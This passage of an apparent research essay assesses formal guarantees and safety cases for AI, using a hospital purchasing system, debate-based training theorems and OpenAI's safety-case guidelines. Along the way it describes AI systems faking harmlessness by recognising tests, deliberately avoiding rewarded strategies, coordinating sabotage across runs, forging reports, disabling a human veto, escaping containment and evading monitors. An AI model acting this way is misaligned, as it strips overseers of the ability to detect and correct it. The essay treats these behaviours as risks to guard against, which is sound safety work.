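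Yao also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. But a network that stays safe by some margin on a bounded range of inputs remains safe after any small enough change to its weights, so such networks occupy more than zero volume.

#### Systems that run in a loop

An agent repeatedly acts and observes the result. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which a network only four units wide keeps taking its own output as its next input. As the permitted number of repetitions grows, the problem of verifying the network goes from NP to NEXP, a provably harder class, and then to undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always give the right answer.

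Nayebi's theorem about checking correctability rests on the same kind of limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limit with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the prediction is always wrong.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, shows that deciding any non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks that process each input once, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. The undecidability follows from Rice's theorem, which covers only what a program does, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes. A property of the program's description, such as having at most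 100 states, remains decidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral.

#### Systems that people design to be checkable

These results all concern a checker that has to handle every system in a large class, including systems built to defeat it. Großmann points out that they are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The hospital has to check only one system, and it can choose one that is easy to check. If the system reads 40 yes-or-no facts, a computer that tests a million situations per second can test every possible combination in 13 days. Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A message of 125 characters, at eight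 bits each, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. Their simplest design adds a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default that the judge is known to accept. The system's final output is then always one the judge accepts, whatever the network does, as long as the network and the judge always finish running. The hospital could use a judge that rejects any command affecting the veto, with "do nothing" as the default. Someone would have to write the judge, but wouldn't have to verify the purchasing network for that property. This judge wouldn't detect a forged shortage report.

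A loop weakens this guarantee because the judge examines one step at a time, as a penalty on change does, and can miss harm that builds up across steps. Melo and colleagues also want a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, so that questions about its whole run remain decidable. They don't claim that this makes the system aligned.

Yao defends worst-case analysis because a capable system doesn't encounter situations at random. If its aims are wrong, it will look for the rare cases where its safeguards fail. This is a strong reason not to trust an opaque network's average behaviour. It doesn't count against systems that people can check completely, and Yao lists limiting AI to what people can verify as one way forward.

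### Estimating failures too rare to find

For most networks, exhaustive proof is out of reach and the worst failures may be too rare for a red team to find. The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate their probability without finding an example. Let M be the system, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

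P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D.

Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features of an action are all extreme, and each is extreme once in 100 cases. If the features are independent, the probability of a response is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling would almost certainly never reveal such an event, but someone who understood the structure could calculate its probability. However, if one hidden cause makes all 20 features extreme together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

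The Center's approach follows the distribution of inputs through the network layer by layer. The simplest version approximates the activity at each layer with a bell curve that has the same average and spread. This can badly underestimate the probability of rare events, even for a single ReLU unit. If the unit's input follows a standard bell curve, its output exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000. The output has an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a bell curve with those values exceeds 4 only about 3.5 times in 10 billion. The approximation captures typical behaviour but underestimates the probability of the rare event by a factor of roughly 90,000. The Center recognises this problem and calls the search for a better measure of fit a major open question.

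Even rough estimates of this kind could help. A system that pretends to be harmless must recognise every test, and it will probably make a mistake occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion cases. A harmless system would cause a complicated catastrophe by chance far less often, so an estimate that could distinguish these rates would expose the pretence. This remains a hope, and the Center acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws dangerous-looking inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

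Work from 2026 mostly improves on sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but for a very simple event, in which a language model ranks one particular word or word fragment highest. Its method multiplies the probabilities of successive steps towards the event. If one run in ten gets from each step to the next, eight steps give a probability of 10⁻⁸. A few thousand runs per step can estimate this, whereas direct sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce the event once.

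Longer outputs are closer to what an agent does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers rare output sequences from one fixed input, and notes that the ideal guide for the search would be the probability of eventually reaching the event. Computing that probability is as hard as the original problem, so researchers need a substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) takes one from the model's internal activity. The method regularly shifts sampling toward partial answers that look closer to the event, and requires no additional training. On safety-related tasks with small and modern large language models, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

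These experiments make probability estimation the most practical way to get a numerical result for a large network, but the result applies only to the event and inputs the researchers chose. A low probability may also be less reassuring when a system is used often. If 1,000 hospitals each place 1,000 orders a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per order will happen about once every three years.

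### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

Even a complete proof about a network does not establish how its outputs affect patients. One critic of provably safe AI illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing system for every legal input. Their proof did not cover short circuits or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming faults account for only about a fifth of the risk.

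The critic doubts that anyone can extend such proofs to the threats that matter most. To prove that a machine never makes harmful DNA, one would have to model what each sequence does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The amount of data is another obstacle, since a map of just a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. The critic accepts that AI will help people write proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models and measurements. The critic expects AI that could supply them to arrive too late to prevent the dangers.

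A leading proponent agreed with most of the points but not with the conclusion. He argued that the impossibility of checking arbitrary programs is irrelevant because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Engineers already have precise models of materials, fluids and circuits, and some researchers are translating such models into languages that a proof checker can read. His aim was also narrower than the critic supposed. He wanted to use software without security holes, and hardware that limits what an AI system can run, to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. An untrusted AI system could design this software and hardware and supply the proofs, which a simple trusted program would check.

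This narrower aim is much more credible, but it leaves out a lot of what people fear. Another participant, who favours software that carries its own proofs, explained that engineers can prove a program always does what its specification requires. To prove that it never harms anything else, they would need to know every way the rest of the world can break, including unknown bugs in other people's software. The hospital could prove that its ordering program never alters the pharmacist's permissions, but it couldn't prove in the same way that no sequence of ordinary orders will crash a supplier's database.

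The critic's objection is weaker against the conditional guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. However, Großmann thinks it is a strong assumption that a world model can be accurate enough in an open and changing environment.

A buyer can check every line of a proof and still not know whether the delivered machine has the same circuits as the one the proof describes. The critic thinks only intensive and continuous inspection could settle this, and that AI companies are unlikely to agree to it. If the hospital's supplier runs the purchasing network on its own computers and retrains it overnight, the earlier proof no longer covers the network, and the hospital may not notice the change.

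## How much confidence a satisfied criterion gives

Suppose a supplier proves that the hospital's purchasing system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster this year. The proof assumes, for instance, that the hospital runs the same network the proof describes. One in a million is therefore the maximum risk *if the proof's assumptions are true*, but the hospital needs to know the overall risk.

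Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connect the two figures. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

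One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored how one form of lithium would react. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

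Physicists put the risk that a new American particle collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere in it about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. The corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

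*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who calls a prediction of low risk meaningless if the uncertainty about its assumptions is much greater than the predicted risk. The paper applies her remark to colliders. But "meaningless" is too strong, because a guarantee can reduce risk a good deal even if its assumptions are doubtful.

### A proof with five assumptions

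Suppose the hospital's proof assumes that:

1. the hospital runs the network that the proof describes;
2. the world model allows for everything suppliers might do;
3. the formal definition of "disaster" covers the disasters the hospital fears;
4. the stock count that the system reads is accurate;
5. the proof contains no mistake.

Each assumption is 98% likely to hold, independently of the others, so all five hold with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904. If any of them fails, the risk of disaster is 5%, the same as for a system without a proof. The total is

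0.904 × 0.000001 + 0.096 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0048,

or about 0.48%. This is ten times better than 5%, but nearly 5,000 times worse than one in a million. The table shows what would improve it.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4805% |
| The proof gives one in a billion instead of one in a million | 0.4804% |
| One assumption becomes certain | 0.39% |
| All five assumptions become 99.5% likely | 0.12% |
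| All five become 99.9996% likely | 0.0002% |

A stronger proof would add almost no confidence, so the supplier would do better to check that the delivered network is the right one and that the stock count matches the shelves.

The 5% risk after a failed assumption is the least certain number here, and Ord and colleagues also consider this term the hardest to estimate. If it were 50%, the total risk would be 4.8%, and the hospital's proven system would be little safer than an ordinary one. The risk could be that high if the system searches for savings so thoroughly that it finds the failed assumption and exploits it.

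One objection to this method is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that it could in general, but when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism links the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. But it is easy to find plausible mechanisms by which a system that controls emergency drugs could cause harm.

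### When assumptions fail together

The calculation treats the five assumptions as independent, but real assumptions often aren't. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, so the theory left out a source of heat, and every model based on the theory was wrong too.

In the hospital, retraining the network overnight would break the first assumption. The new network might also place orders that the world model does not cover, and it might corrupt the stock count.

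Links between the assumptions can make the guarantee fail less often. If all five always hold or fail together, and each still has a 98% chance of holding, the guarantee fails 2% of the time, compared with 9.6% if they are independent. With the risk after failure still at 5%, the total risk falls from 0.48% to 0.10%. But if the risk after failure rises to 50% because nothing is left to limit the damage when everything fails at once, the total risk is 1%, about twice the figure for independent assumptions.

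Shared assumptions also weaken backup arguments. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, as a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did. The study argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that if they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that observations of stars would rule out the dangerous kinds even if both of those arguments were wrong.

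Suppose the hospital gets a second proof with five assumptions of its own, and the 5% risk applies only if both proofs fail. Both fail with probability 0.096², or 0.92%, which lowers the total risk from 0.48% to about 0.046%. If the two proofs share one assumption, the world model, they both fail 2.6% of the time and the total risk is 0.13%, nearly three times as high.

### A criterion inside a safety case

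A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they consider those systems safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

A formal criterion can turn the vague question "Is this system safe?" into several that people can investigate. For the hospital, the questions are whether each of the five assumptions holds. An engineer can test the first by comparing the delivered file with the one in the proof, and a pharmacist can test the fourth by counting boxes. Another team can check the proof. The world model and the definition of disaster are harder to test, but the hospital at least knows that it has to examine them.

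*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers a more realistic case. It outlines how an AI company could argue that a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside the company won't sabotage the work, for example with false results. Its main evidence is theory about a training method, whereas earlier sketches had relied on test results.

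The training method is debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. The debaters break a large claim into smaller ones and pursue only one at a time until the person can judge what remains. If the dispute is about a long computer program, for instance, the person might only have to check which version of a software library the company uses.

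### What the debate theorem promises

Early versions of debate had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a purchasing plan is safe because each of ten suppliers is reliable. She and her opponent Bob both know that one supplier is about to fail, but neither can work out which. Bob has to challenge one supplier, and he has only a one in ten chance of picking the right one, so Alice usually wins with a claim they both know is false.

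In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) fix this by changing Bob's task. He now gives a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw. In the example, he could say that each supplier is 90% likely to be reliable but that they aren't all reliable. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks a reliable supplier, Bob's 90% is only 10 points too low, so she gains little. But if Bob assigns low probabilities to true claims, an honest Alice who knows the answers can expose him.

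This works only if small error rates in the argument's parts are unlikely to change its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if an error rate of at most e in each part changes the conclusion with probability at most ρe. Suppose an argument concludes that a generic drug works because 8 of 12 trials found that it does. It loses its majority if two of those eight trials are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most e, we expect at most 8e of them to be wrong, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 8e/2 = 4e, and the argument is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of 100 claims to be true has ρ = 100.

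Their result about training applies to debates that divide a question into d levels. Suppose that, on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, some available version of Alice could answer every smaller question correctly. Suppose also that the arguments are ρ-stable on all but the same share. If training reaches a point where Alice can't gain more than a tiny amount by changing her strategy, given that Bob adapts to it, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε.

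With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time. But each condition must fail on at most one question in 25,600, and training must come within about 0.00004 of the best possible reward, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. With ρ = 100, each condition must fail on at most one question in ten billion.

If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but Bob can still defeat false claims. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. However, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the theorem's bound on how much more he needs grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten, so "comparable effort" is a fair description only when q is small.

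The 95% is also an average over the questions the theorem assumes the agent was trained on, so an agent could reach it by answering ordinary questions correctly and still lie about the rare ones that matter most.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each claim by itself. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. In a safety case built on the first version, the fifth assumption would have been false.

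### What the debate case still has to show by other means

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The case for safety has four main claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate about as well as it can | Proof that good play doesn't take too much computing power; signs that training has levelled off | The agent may have avoided some strategies on purpose |
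| An agent that debates well is nearly always correct | Proof that a short debate matches a full examination of every argument; trial debates with human judges | Judges may share biases, and arguments may not be stable |
| Its error rate stays low in use | Training continues while people use it | This works only if a few mistakes do little harm |
| So few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Errors may be coordinated |

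Proofs therefore cover parts of the first two claims, and the rest depends on experiments and judgement. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank. They also have no reliable way to detect exploration hacking, in which an agent deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays the same. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding such strategies.

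Researchers can test human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the judges may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. Some false arguments could also go undetected because the judge sees only a small part of them. For example, Alice might use "in stock" to mean "on the shelf" in one claim and "on order" in another. Other forms of debate let Bob challenge such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

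The last claim in the table shows how much can depend on errors being independent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one action in a thousand is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more bad actions. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same error rate. Continued training helps only if it changes the agent before the tenth bad action. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the agent might coordinate its bad actions, even between runs, by interfering with the resets or predicting what other copies of itself will do.

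Buhl and colleagues also limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do much damage. The hospital's system wouldn't qualify, because a single decision to carry out plan E (forging reports and disabling the pharmacist's veto) causes a loss of 1,000. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The later theorem supplies a protocol that they had described as forthcoming, but it doesn't fill the gaps about deliberate avoidance or human judgement.

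### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents escaped their restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines for the most advanced AI training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any such run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as AI becomes more capable.

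OpenAI's guidelines concentrate on training systems to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that they include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, attacking the containment to find weaknesses, and keeping records that nobody can alter. They cover training but not later use. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not help write the safety case must write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company must also be ready to pause training if a new problem invalidates the case.

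These accounts contain no formal criterion for the AI system's behaviour and no proof. Their most precise rule applies to the company's conduct. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically. Anyone with access to the records could check whether the company follows this rule, but they couldn't tell from that how much risk remains.

The dissenting report resembles Ord and colleagues' recommendation that one team estimate a risk and another look for flaws in the estimate. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought implementing them fully would be far better than existing practice.

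OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was using several layers of protection so that it depended less on any one layer. How much this helps again depends on whether the layers fail together. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same weakness defeats both. For example, a system that can break out of its containment might also know how to avoid the monitor.

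### False assurance or a list of gaps

A formal guarantee could make people less careful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises existing work on alignment safety cases for borrowing the name of an established practice without enough of its substance. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment safety cases have tended to justify a finished system when the developer wants to deploy it. A proof is easy to use as this kind of justification because it comes with an impressive number and its own list of things to check.

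In the hospital example, false assurance could do harm if the proof persuaded the hospital to stop reviewing orders, which would make a disaster more likely whenever an assumption failed. The hospital would be worse off than with an unproved system only if the risk of disaster after a failed assumption rose from 5% to more than 52%, since 0.096 × 0.52 ≈ 0.05. A single hospital would have to be extremely careless for the risk to rise that much.

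Wider use is more likely to cancel the proof's benefit. If one hospital would have bought the system without a proof but eleven buy it with a proof, the expected number of disasters rises from 0.05 to 0.053.

The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. A 10% chance that something nobody listed is wrong would raise the total risk from 0.48% to 0.93%. Making each of the five listed assumptions 99.5% likely would then reduce the risk only to 0.61%. The people who assessed the American collider also had a long list, and the mistake was in something they hadn't thought to question.

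Still, a vague safety argument has at least as many hidden assumptions, and a formal criterion can expose some of them. Buhl and colleagues could identify the missing evidence about stability because the debate theorem requires stability. OpenAI's guidelines call for monitoring that catches a high proportion of bad actions. The debate case offers a way to decide how high that proportion should be, because the developer has to estimate how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster and how many the system could get past the safeguards.

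This benefit doesn't depend on completing the proof. In the discussion of his *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah hoped for an adequate informal solution because he doubted there was time for a formal one. Wei Dai replied with MIRI's deconfusion argument, that theory also helps informal reasoning. Both can be right, because a developer may have to act without a theorem and still use an unfinished one to decide what to test next.

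The case for formal criteria therefore seems stronger to me, as long as developers report the total risk and not just the figure from the proof. They should tell the hospital "about 0.48%, mostly because of these five assumptions", not "one in a million". The 98% figures are guesses, but rough guesses about the assumptions are better than none, because taking the proof's figure at face value amounts to guessing 100% for each one. Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection and supposed, for the sake of argument, that their whole method had a 90% chance of being wrong. Even then, their estimate for the one-in-a-billion report would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's own figure.
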